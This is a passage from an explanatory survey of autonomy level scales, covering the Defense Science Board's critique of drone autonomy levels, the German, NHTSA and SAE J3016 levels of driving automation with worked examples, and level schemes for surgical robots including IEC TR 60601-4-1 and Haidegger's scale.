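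The task force's main complaint was that levels make designers concentrate on the computer rather than on how it and its operator work together. If a program treats levels as milestones, its engineers add functions to the vehicle to reach the next one. The task force thought this led to brittle machines, which do well in expected situations and badly in others, and that the services then needed extra people to fill the gaps. Engineers also neglected the displays that let operators check whether a vehicle was following their priorities, so operators did not trust it.

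The board also objected that levels imply a vehicle can work at one level for a whole mission. A drone might need a pilot for takeoff and landing but follow waypoints by itself on the way to its target. It can also be at several levels at once, such as when it steers itself while one person studies its video and another decides whether to fire a missile. Engineers had already run into this problem. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a test station for controlling several drones, with separate levels for allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control.

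The board traced much of the trouble to popular versions of Sheridan's levels. Sheridan had meant the levels to describe what a human and a computer were doing at a given time in a mission. Military planners turned them into development goals, each supposedly harder than the last. But as Brooks's nut program showed, a machine can move up and down the scale from one decision to the next without anyone improving it.

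Finally, the board worried that levels encouraged fears of machines nobody controls. It insisted that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, because people supervise all of them to some degree. Whether that is true depends partly on the definition of "supervise". A drone that has lost its radio link still follows limits people set before takeoff, but nobody can supervise it at that moment in the usual sense.

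The board's objections to using a single number as a development plan are strong. They apply less well to ALFUS, since Huang and colleagues had already argued against a single number and noted that scores could vary during a mission. They apply even less well to schemes that give each function its own level, such as the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Those schemes help designers decide what to give the human and what to give the computer, which is the decision the board wanted them to make more carefully.

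### Three views instead of a level

In place of levels, the board proposed that designers examine every system from three points of view.

The echelon view is about who in the chain of command gets help from a computer. A pilot or sensor operator controls one vehicle, a section leader plans a mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for surprises. The board found that most autonomy helped the pilot. Commanders still assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software was well suited to the job. A scale that rates vehicles would not show this opportunity because the software would not be on a vehicle.

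The mission view divides the work into a beginning, when software can plan the route and take off, a middle, when it can watch for signs that the plan is out of date, and an end, when it can sort the data and land. The board thought developers had put most of their effort into the routine part of the middle, such as following a planned route, and too little into adapting when targets, weather or the vehicle's condition changed.

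The third view covers five trade-offs that more autonomy can upset:

| Trade-off | Possible gain | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | Failure in unfamiliar ones |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Better use of computing power | Sticking to a plan that no longer fits |
| Central or distributed control | Decisions at the right place in the chain of command | A great deal of coordination |
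| Local or global view | The right amount of detail for the area | More data than people can use |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Trust, and more attention to the overall mission | Breakdowns in cooperation |

The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US military used for surveillance and missile strikes, illustrates several of these. The extra data it collected required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The board also thought that automating takeoff and landing could reduce 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs. Military planners had expected drones to maintain 20 surveillance orbits, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. A single combat air patrol could need 170 people.

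For small drones that soldiers carried, one person often flew the aircraft while another watched raw video. The board said that existing software could let one part-time operator tell several drones what kind of object to look for and where. The software would plan the flights and alert the operator when it found something. A designer who considered only whether the drone could fly itself would overlook the work of watching the video.

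The framework is harder to use than a scale, because a buyer cannot rank two drones with it or put the result into one line of a contract. The board also said that balancing performance against resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness, which designers did not have. The framework's advantage is that it makes designers consider the people who will have to deal with the machine's failures.

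### Experience without much opposition

The chairs of the task force, Robin Murphy and James Shields, warned that most experience with uncrewed systems had come from places with little threat, where nobody challenged American control of the air. They told developers to consider physical attacks, jamming and cyberattacks. In their briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), they also recommended having people play the enemy and respond to American systems in tests.

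The warning matters because remote control, the lowest level on nearly every scale, can look safer than it is. Air & Space Forces Magazine later explained that keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes some 200 people and a continuous, high-capacity data link. An enemy can defeat the aircraft by jamming the link, as often happened to drones in the war in Ukraine after 2022. According to a NIST background sheet, a vehicle at the highest ALFUS level must operate without its link to the operator. But it must then perceive its surroundings by itself, and an enemy can interfere with that too. The board noted that the most reliable range sensors used lasers, which could reveal the vehicle's position and could be affected by dust, smoke and fog.

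Good results in uncontested airspace are therefore weak evidence of how either kind of vehicle would perform in contested airspace. A remotely controlled drone may have succeeded because nobody jammed it, and a more autonomous one because nobody tried to deceive it.

### What happened to the levels

The main argument for keeping levels is that people need a quick way to describe what they want. Huang and colleagues wrote that military users had struggled for years to describe their requirements in common terms. They wanted a simple summary for senior decision makers and detailed measurements for engineers and testers. The Defense Science Board's framework serves the engineers better, but a general or a member of the public is unlikely to work through its five trade-offs to learn what a drone does.

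A later proposal tried to keep the convenience of levels without giving each drone a single number. In *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, combat pilots describe what a drone must do and work with engineers to assign a level to each function. Its example is a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra weapons for crewed fighters. For basic flying, the drone must get from takeoff to landing without direct control by a remote pilot or the formation leader. This requires at least Level 3 (full automation), and Level 5 (autonomous) is preferred. Navigation and teamwork are rated separately, so the drone can be at several levels at once, which meets one of the board's objections. The pilots' descriptions matter more than the numbers, since "no direct control from takeoff to landing" would be clear without a level.

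The idea of levels survived in some US defense reports after 2012. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) still promised benefits from "increased levels of autonomy". Mica Endsley, who wrote it as the service's chief scientist, had developed the ten-level table with Kaber in the 1990s. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) instead defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to someone or something with authority to act within set limits. It also reported that the vast majority of the military's robots and uncrewed vehicles still worked by remote control.

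The board's advice did not produce a common replacement either. Deptula, Penney and Olsen (2022), the last a serving Air Force major, wrote about the Mitchell Institute's five-level scale for an Air Force magazine and hoped the whole service would adopt it. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them from the drone company Exyn, offered the industry another set of levels and conceded that they were adding to a number that had been growing since about 2002. In Australia, Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, was still urging the air force to stop treating "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

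## Levels for cars, 2012 to 2021

The best-known levels for cars originated in a legal question. Around 2010, several research teams had cars that could steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, but it was unclear whether their drivers could lawfully stop watching the road. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) asked a group that included engineers and lawyers to find out. The group described several degrees of automation so that the lawyers could assess each one, and SAE International later based its levels on them.

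### The German degrees and the law

Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (2012), defined five degrees by what the driver still has to do:

- **Driver only:** The driver steers and controls the speed for the whole trip.
- **Assisted:** The system does one of these jobs within certain limits, and the driver does the other.
- **Partial automation:** The system does both for a time, but the driver has to watch constantly and be ready to take over at any moment.
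- **High automation:** The driver can stop watching but has to take over when the system issues a request, which comes with enough warning.
- **Full automation:** The system still requests a takeover at its limits, but it brings the car to a minimal risk condition if the driver does not respond.

The group invented a motorway assistant, a motorway chauffeur and a motorway pilot to compare the last three levels. All three work at the same speeds and differ only in how they divide the work between driver and system. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the pilot brakes to a standstill, while the chauffeur cannot always reach a safe state.

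German traffic law required a human driver to control the car and pay attention to the road. Gasser and colleagues found that partial automation was compatible with these duties, since a driver who is watching can override the system if, for example, it follows the car ahead too closely. High automation conflicted with them because its benefit is that the driver may look away. A driver who has stopped watching cannot decide whether to intervene, so the driver is no longer deciding to let the car carry on. BASt concluded that drivers who relied on high or full automation would break existing law.

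Partial automation also had a legal problem, because an international rule on steering equipment required automatic steering to switch off above 12 kilometers per hour. The motorway assistant was compatible with the driver's duties, but authorities could not have approved it for motorway speeds until that rule changed.

The group also looked at who would pay for crashes. German law presumed the driver was at fault unless the driver proved otherwise, and BASt doubted this would remain fair if drivers were allowed to look away. With high or full automation, the manufacturer might be liable for any crash unless another road user broke the rules or the driver overrode the system.

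German lawmakers later removed the main obstacle by amending the Road Traffic Act. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the amendment permitted highly and fully automated driving functions, changed drivers' rights and duties, and doubled the maximum liability of a vehicle's holder. The lawyers' distinction between drivers who must keep watching and those who need not remained after the law changed, and it now separates SAE Levels 2 and 3.

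### The American scale of 2013

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote its levels because several states had passed laws allowing self-driving cars on their roads, and some had asked the agency how to test them safely. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* (2013) offered advice and a five-level scale, from ordinary cars to driverless ones.

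At Level 1, the car automates one function, such as braking, or several that work independently. At Level 2, at least two functions work together, so the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be available to take over, with enough warning to do so comfortably. At Level 4, the car drives for an entire trip, with or without anyone inside, and nobody has to be available to take over.

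NHTSA's Level 1 included systems that act only in emergencies, such as electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. Stability control had been compulsory on new light vehicles since the 2011 model year, so every new American car was at least Level 1. A car with no other automation would be Level 0 under the later SAE rules, which leave out momentary interventions.

The American scale had a gap between its top two levels, 3 and 4. The German motorway pilot can stop safely without the driver's help, but it cannot be Level 4 because the driver still has to drive to and from the motorway, and Level 4 covers an entire trip. Level 3 does not describe it well either, because safety at that level depends on a driver who is available to take over.

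### How SAE changed the German levels

Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar on SAE International's committee, announced its six levels shortly before they came out. His *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* described a 12-page report, which SAE International published in January 2014 as J3016, the number the standard still has. SAE International later explained that the committee largely adopted BASt's levels because they described what systems do without setting requirements, and because it wanted to change only what was necessary. The committee added a sixth level at the top, renamed the two below it and defined more of the terms.

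The three scales compare roughly as follows:

| Division of work | BASt | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does all the driving | Driver only | 0 | 0, no automation |
| The system steers or controls the speed | Assisted | 1 | 1, driver assistance |
| The system does both while the driver watches | Partial | 2 | 2, partial automation |
| The system drives, and a person takes over on request | High | 3 | 3, conditional automation |
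| The system drives and handles its own failures, under limited conditions | Full | 4 if it covers the entire trip | 4, high automation |
| The system drives wherever a person could | No equivalent | 4 | 5, full automation |

Templeton's *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving* describes Level 5 as the result of splitting NHTSA's Level 4 in two, while SAE International traces it to the German list. Both accounts agree that the new level separates a car that can drive everywhere from one that needs no human help but only works in certain places.

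The new names can mislead anyone who reads German and American documents together. "High automation" is Level 3 in BASt's terms and Level 4 in SAE's. "Full automation" could mean that a car works only on motorways or that it works on every road.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions only for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving. SAE's public summary, *Automated Driving*, called the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a key distinction. It also described the levels as technical rather than legal, although the German group had made a distinction at the same step to answer a legal question.

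### Revisions from 2016 to 2026

SAE International (2016) revised the information report into a 30-page recommended practice. It kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the levels but clarified the lower ones. It also defined all six levels in detail, replaced the vaguer term "driving mode" with "operational design domain", and stated explicitly that emergency braking and similar systems were not driving automation.

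In the same year, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's definitions as the single federal set, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOT Releases Policy for Driverless Vehicle Testing and Deployment on US Roads*. This gave American regulators and engineers one scale instead of two.

SAE International (2018) kept the six levels again. The changes in 2018 were small but useful. The scope now mentioned fallback among the roles that define a level, and where the 2016 text had referred to "ADS-equipped vehicles" at Levels 3 to 5, SAE International referred to "features". (An ADS, or automated driving system, is one that can do the whole driving task.)

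SAE International worked with the International Organization for Standardization on the 2021 revision. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, told SAE International in an interview that they removed a lot of North American jargon and that remote driving was one of the hardest issues. They also clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and began calling Level 1 and 2 features "driver support". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the standard expanded from technical vocabulary to cover human roles, and then fleets and remote assistance centers.

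A later revision of J3016, dated September 20, 2026, has 52 pages and still runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International replaced the short names with descriptions of what people have to do. At Level 3, for example, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person has to drive after an alert or an obvious breakdown. At Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk." The descriptions are clearer than "conditional" and "high", from which drivers cannot tell whether they may stop watching the road, but they are not the formal definitions. SAE also stresses that J3016 is not a safety standard.

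### Five questions that assign a level

The 2021 text builds the levels from five elements. SAE International also draws them as a flow chart, which amounts to asking these questions about a feature:

1. Does it steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also detect every relevant object and event on the road and respond to it? If not, it is Level 2.
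4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? If it sometimes relies on a person, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

"Sustained" means that the system keeps doing its part of the driving both during and between events. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so the driver's job stays the same.

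The third question concerns what the standard calls object and event detection and response. Level 1 and 2 features do some of this, as when a car slows down behind a truck. But they cannot recognize or respond to everything, so the driver has to keep watching.

The answers lead to the following division of roles:

| Level and 2021 name | The user | The system |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Does all the driving | May give warnings or intervene for a moment |
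| 1. Driver assistance | Does the rest of the driving, supervises, and takes over immediately when necessary | Steers or controls the speed, and switches off immediately on request |
| 2. Partial driving automation | Watches the road, supervises, and takes over immediately when necessary | Steers and controls the speed, and switches off immediately on request |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | Need not supervise, but takes over after a request or an obvious breakdown | Does all the driving within its domain, and issues a request in time if it fails or is about to leave the domain |
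| 4. High driving automation | Is a passenger or is not in the vehicle | Does all the driving within its domain, and reaches a minimal risk condition without help |
| 5. Full driving automation | Is a passenger or is not in the vehicle | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive |

At Level 3, the user must respond when the system asks them to take over, but doesn't have to monitor it before then. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having watched it. After making the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user must also respond to an obvious breakdown that triggers no request, such as a burst tire that pulls the car to one side. But the user isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the system can drive without it.

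A Level 4 car may still prompt someone in the driver's seat to take over. A freeway feature might do so shortly before the freeway ends, because the passenger must drive the rest of the way. If the passenger is asleep, the car will stop safely but will not reach the destination. The car may also delay handing over control when the passenger requests it, for example in the middle of a tight curve or in a convoy too closely spaced for a human driver.

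Levels 3 and 4 can look the same from outside. If the user of a Level 3 feature ignores a request to take over, the car may stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback. A Level 4 car with a fault may also stop in its lane, but that stop can count as a minimal risk condition. The difference is that only the Level 3 car's manufacturer was relying on a person to respond.

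### Design intent, names and fractions

Because a feature's level depends on the manufacturer's design intent, SAE International holds that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish the level. The manufacturer assigns it based on that intent and what it knows from development and testing. The manufacturer then has to tell users, for instance in the owner's manual, what the feature can do and what they must do themselves.

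A failure therefore does not change a feature's level. A Level 5 feature that encounters one road it cannot handle is still Level 5. A person who falls asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user, the standard's term for someone who must be able to take over.

An obvious weakness of this rule is that manufacturers classify their own products. Evidence about a feature's design can still show that its label is wrong, although a road test cannot prove that a level is correct. For example, SAE International says that a feature does not meet the definition of Level 4 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. Wendling also expected lawsuits and competitors to discourage false labels. If a company promised Level 3 and its car then warned drivers whenever they looked away for more than two seconds, rivals would probably point this out.

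*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats a level and an operational design domain together as the developer's promise to the public. This is a sensible reading, since people can learn from a level what the developer has undertaken to provide, but not whether the developer succeeded.

SAE International also insists that the levels are names rather than ranks. Level 4 is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than Level 3, nor will it necessarily arrive later. The numbers are ordered in one sense, because each of the first four questions adds something that the system does, but this order reveals little about the engineering. Gasser and colleagues had expected manufacturers to go through partial and high automation before full automation, because skipping them would be too great a technical leap. SAE's rule keeps such forecasts out of the scale.

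Fractions such as Level 2.5 are not allowed, and neither is "Level 2-Plus", a term some suppliers use for advanced Level 2 systems. A feature that can pull onto the shoulder by itself in most places, but not on a bridge that has no shoulder, is still Level 3 rather than "partial Level 4", because someone must be ready to take over on the bridge. Wendling likewise rejected "Level 2-Plus" because a car that drives well but sometimes makes mistakes still needs a driver who pays attention. A better Level 2 system may well deserve its own name, but a number between 2 and 3 would suggest that the driver only has to watch some of the time.

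Levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles. One car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner could use all four on the way to work and drive the rest of the way at Level 0. Calling it a "Level 4 car" would be dangerous if the owner thought that meant they could sleep on the highway. The exception is a vehicle that only a machine is meant to drive, which in effect has the same level as its driving feature.

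### Two axes in one scale

The first four questions ask who does what, while the fifth asks where and when. SAE International acknowledges that these are independent matters and that, for simplicity, the standard "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels." The result looks like this:

| Division of roles | Limited conditions | Wherever a typical driver could drive |
|---|---|---|
| The driver does part of the driving or supervises | Levels 1 and 2 | No separate level |
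| A person takes over on request | Level 3 | No separate level |
| The system does everything, including the fallback | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Only the bottom row has a separate level for unlimited conditions. Levels 4 and 5 divide the roles in the same way and differ only in their conditions. A car that could drive on every road but needed a person for the fallback would be Level 3, the same as a car that works only in freeway traffic jams.

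The German group, Gasser and colleagues, had treated the range of speeds as a second dimension of automated driving, separate from the degree of automation. They thought automation was easier at low speeds because a slow car can stop sooner.

Except at Levels 0 and 5, a level alone is an incomplete description, so SAE combines it with an operational design domain. It calls the combination a usage specification, such as "Level 4, at low speeds in designated urban centers." The domain does not reflect ability alone, because a manufacturer may also limit a feature for business reasons, such as expected revenue or the risk it is willing to accept.

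### Why Level 5 depends on a human driver

SAE International defines Level 5 by the conditions a typically skilled person could reasonably manage in a conventional vehicle, because no car could drive in literally all conditions. A deep enough flood will stop any car, and a blizzard can leave any driver unable to see the road. When conditions become too bad for a typically skilled person, a Level 5 car may pull over and wait for them to improve.

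Someone who cannot drive, such as a blind person, could use a Level 4 taxi only within its service area, but a Level 5 car could take them anywhere a human driver could go. This difference is why SAE International objects to calling a low-speed city shuttle "fully automated", however little help it needs.

Under the standard, a Level 5 car only has to cover its own region of the world, and limits unrelated to its technical ability do not count against it. A car that can handle every road in the United States may be Level 5 even if Canadian law keeps it from crossing the border.

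The typical driver is a benchmark for where a Level 5 car can drive, not how safely, so the car might crash more or less often than a person would. The benchmark applies only to roads and other places open to public traffic, such as parking areas, so a Level 5 car does not have to be able to cross a field, even if many drivers could.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Remote driving is not automation, but people outside a vehicle can still have a role at every level. The 2021 text gives them different titles depending on what they do:

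| Level | User in the vehicle | User elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Driver | Remote driver |
| 3 | Fallback-ready user | Remote fallback-ready user |
| 4 and 5 | Passenger | Remote assistant, or dispatcher who puts the vehicle into service |

A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, sometimes with help from the car, as when a person outside it supervises a Level 2 parking feature. A remote fallback-ready user becomes a remote driver only when the system issues a request to take over or something obviously breaks.

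In earlier versions, a vehicle designed to operate without a driver inside had to be Level 4 or 5. The 2021 text also allows such a vehicle to be Level 3 if the remote user can respond both to requests and to obvious breakdowns. This condition is demanding because a person in the driver's seat can feel a tire burst, but a remote user would need sensors and a working link to learn of it in time.

A remote assistant's advice can be detailed. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unexpected construction, and the assistant gives it a new path around the site. The vehicle still steers, brakes and monitors its surroundings itself, so it remains Level 4.

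Wendling illustrated the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 with a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The vehicle is Level 3 if a person in the operations center steers it around the car with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the maneuver.

The joystick case is less clear under the standard. SAE International also says that people may temporarily drive such vehicles to deal with a failure or a brief departure from the operational design domain. It gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks at the roadside, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard. That vehicle reached a minimal risk condition without help, and the vehicle behind the double-parked car may have done so too. A better test is whether the vehicle needs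 the remote person to take over before it can reach a safe state. If it does, it is Level 3.

Remote assistance can also come close to driving. Recognizing objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and an assistant who tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag has done some of that work. SAE International still treats the system as performing the whole task. This is defensible because the car had already stopped safely and needed the advice only to continue its trip. It would be harder to defend if the car kept moving and relied on the answer to avoid a crash.

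In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program affiliated with SAE International, published recommendations for training and assessing remote assistants. AVSC (2026) describes their work as support for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which matches the 2021 division of roles.

### Five cases

The table applies the five questions to five cases, assuming that each feature works as its manufacturer intended. A dash means that an earlier answer already determined the level.

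| Case | Steers or controls speed? | Does both? | Detects and responds to everything relevant? | Always handles the fallback? | Limited domain? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Yes | No | – | – | – | 1 |
| Remotely driven car with no automation | No | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Traffic-jam pilot that relies on the driver for fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | 3 |
| Airport shuttle on a fenced track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
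| Prototype robotaxi with a safety driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver steers, watches the road and the system, and brakes if the system fails to keep that distance, as it may in a curve. If the driver also turns on a feature that keeps the car centered in its lane, the combination is Level 2, because the car now steers too.

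The remotely driven car is Level 0 because a person does all of the driving. If it had adaptive cruise control and the remote driver turned that on, the car would operate at Level 1.

The name "traffic-jam pilot" does not determine a feature's level. SAE International gives a Level 3 example that drives in dense freeway traffic and issues a request for the driver to take over when the traffic clears. The same feature would be Level 4, like BASt's motorway pilot, if it could always reach a minimal risk condition without the driver, and Level 2 if the driver had to watch the road the whole time. A buyer should therefore find out what happens when nobody responds to a request.

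SAE International puts airport shuttles like the one in the table at Level 4, but its definition of a motor vehicle excludes anything that runs only on rails. Strictly, then, a shuttle on rails has no SAE level. A shuttle with rubber tires on a fenced road fits the standard much better.

SAE International says it would be wrong to call a prototype Level 2 if its manufacturer intends the finished feature to work without supervision, even though the prototype's safety driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary, just like the driver of a Level 2 car. Gasser and colleagues mention an early prototype of this kind, Leonie, from the Technical University of Braunschweig. It drove along the city's ring road without a driver's intervention, although a person sat ready to take over in an emergency.

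The rule makes sense to an engineer, since the design does not change when a safety driver gets in, but it could badly mislead the safety driver. The person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 vehicle is normally a passenger, but a safety driver who behaved like one could cause a crash. The test operator has to give safety drivers separate instructions, because the prototype's level describes how the manufacturer hopes it will work without them.

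## Levels for surgical robots, 2015 to 2026

SAE International revised its levels for cars in September 2016. Six months later, Yang, Cambias and ten colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots in *Medical robotics*. They cited the car levels, noted that medical robots had no equivalent, and offered their own as a starting point for discussion. Most of the group were engineers, but it included a neurosurgeon and a science fiction writer. Many later writers on surgical robots have used or adapted the six levels.

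| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows commands, perhaps scaling movements down | Controls every movement | Remote-controlled surgical robot |
| 1. Robot assistance | Gives some mechanical guidance | Keeps continuous control | Tool that the robot holds back at the edge of a safe area |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a particular task | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if necessary | Robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon indicates |
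| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task and performs it | Chooses or approves a strategy | Prosthetic leg that adjusts when it senses that the wearer wants to move |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | Robot that works like a surgeon in training |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | "Robotic surgeon", still science fiction in 2017 |

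The names of the top three levels come from the car scale, but their meanings differ. A Level 4 car handles its own failures and needs nobody to watch it, while a Level 4 surgical robot works under a doctor's supervision. Levels 3 and 4 are separated by who handles the fallback in cars, but by who makes the decisions in surgery. Someone who knows only the car scale could therefore badly overestimate how independent a Level 4 surgical robot is.

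Yang and colleagues also left out the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car's driving feature is meant to work. A robot that could remove gallbladders without any supervision but could not do any other operation would be too independent for their Level 4. It might be Level 5, since it needs no human, but Yang and colleagues add that Level 5 could mean a machine capable of every procedure a general surgeon performs, and on that reading the robot fits no level. The car scale avoids this problem by putting a driverless car with a limited domain at Level 4.

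### A device that practices medicine

The group proposed levels mainly because of regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine. A Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be a device that also practices medicine. Suppose such a robot finds during an operation that a tumor has spread and decides to remove more tissue than planned. If that decision were unwise, it would look more like a doctor's mistake than a device failure such as a jammed motor, which would clearly be the FDA's concern.

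Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA could certify the safety of the robot's design, while the medical profession could license the robot as it does human surgeons. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) endorsed a similar proposal to license autonomous medical AI and keep reassessing it.

A higher level could also mean a slower and more expensive review. The FDA has cleared most surgical robots through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Future robots might instead need premarket approval, the strictest process. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of manufacturers in which the average cost of bringing a device to market was $31 million with 510(k) and $94 million with premarket approval. The 510(k) process took an average of 10 months from first filing to clearance. Premarket approval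 took an average of 54 months, but that was measured from first contact with the agency to the market, so the two times are not directly comparable.

Manufacturers have other reasons to leave the surgeon in control. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues explain in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* that the da Vinci copies the surgeon's movements exactly and makes no decisions, which helped such robots win approval. This also allowed the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, to argue that the surgeon is responsible for everything except technical failures. Of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company up to 2016, only two reached trial.

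A robot's level partly reflects what regulators and lawyers will accept. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, point out that the da Vinci could move autonomously but was not approved to do so. With the Mako, a robotic arm for joint replacement, the surgeon moves the cutting tool, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the boundary of the bone to be removed. Yip and Das saw little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool, and attributed the arrangement mostly to what the FDA considered safe to hand over to a computer.

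### Scoring the four functions

Two months after the six levels appeared, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017) published a different approach in its technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1. The work had begun in 2006 among engineers writing a safety standard for personal care robots. A joint group on medical equipment, which first met in 2011, hoped to use the degree of autonomy to distinguish medical robots from other devices. It then realized that many ordinary devices also had some autonomy, so the report covers those too. The report is guidance for manufacturers on managing risk, and IEC considered higher autonomy too new for a general standard.

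The report divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it, the same four functions that Endsley and Kaber used in the 1990s. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2020) reproduces the report's ten-row table, which is the Kaber and Endsley table with new names. For example, "action support" became "teleoperation", and "rigid system" became "guided decision".

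IEC gives three methods of classification, which it calls descriptive, binary and weighted. Nagy and Haidegger also express the result as a single score from 0, for no autonomy, to 1, for full autonomy. Each function gets a score, and the total is scaled to fit that range. With equal weights, this means:

Degree of autonomy = (monitoring + generating + selecting + executing) ÷ 4

Suppose a function scores 0 if the human performs it, 1 if the machine does, and 0.5 if they share it. In the 2022 tests of the suturing robot STAR on artificial bowel, the robot and its operator both monitored the work (0.5), the robot calculated the stitching plans (1), the operator picked one (0), and the robot sewed (1). The total is 2.5 out of 4, so the degree of autonomy is 0.625.

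In live pigs, the operator also adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved the firing of the needle. If execution therefore counts as shared, the score falls to 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for the da Vinci and for ROBODOC, a robot that cuts cavities in bone for knee implants. ROBODOC's software plans the cuts from a scan, and the surgeon checks the plan and supervises the cutting.

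| Robot | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Executing | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR in live pigs | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| STAR on artificial bowel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| ROBODOC | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |

The score reflects the change in the STAR operator's job, which the six levels would not show because the robot generates plans for a human to choose from in both cases. However, the combination for STAR in live pigs matches none of the ten rows, because they cover only a few of the 81 ways to assign four functions to a human, a machine or both.

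Different arrangements can get the same score. A machine that shared the monitoring, generating and selecting with a human and did the executing itself would also score 0.625, as STAR does. But that machine would help choose the plan, while STAR leaves the choice entirely to its operator. A surgeon would probably want to know this before using either one.

A higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily increase risk. IEC lists faster reactions, more consistent procedures and lower overall risk among the possible benefits. But autonomy can also leave operators out of the loop, so IEC tells manufacturers to consider operators' situation awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction.

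### Haidegger's levels

Tamás Haidegger, an engineer at Óbuda University in Budapest, wanted something easier to use than a score. *Level of Autonomy for surgical robotics* (2019), which announced his new scale, described the lack of benchmarks and standards as a major barrier to autonomous surgical robots. Nagy and Haidegger objected that Yang's middle levels gave no way to determine how much supervision a robot needed, even though most existing autonomous functions fell there. Haidegger's scale has the following levels:

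- **Level 0:** People do everything, without an active robot.
- **Level 1:** The robot performs low-level functions, such as copying the surgeon's movements or filtering out tremor.
- **Level 2:** The robot completes particular tasks by itself, such as drilling bone or closing a wound, perhaps only for a short time.
- **Level 3:** The robot completes large sections of an operation and makes minor decisions, while a person who understands the situation supervises.
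- **Level 4:** The robot carries out a whole procedure from a plan that a person has approved. The person can only stop it in an emergency, and the robot must be able to finish even if nobody answers its request for help.
- **Level 5:** The robot handles all conditions, including some in which the best human would fail.

Level 4 on Haidegger's scale is much closer to Level 4 for cars, because the robot cannot rely on a person to rescue it. Level 5 is harder to reach than its equivalent for cars, because a robot as capable as a typical surgeon would not qualify, whereas a Level 5 car only has to drive where a typical driver could.

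A robot's score on the scale is still a poor guide to how hard its job is. ROBODOC, which cuts bone, and STAR, which sutures bowel, have the same score in the table above. Bone is rigid, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation. Bowel stretches and moves with the patient's breathing, so a robot cannot simply follow movements calculated beforehand.

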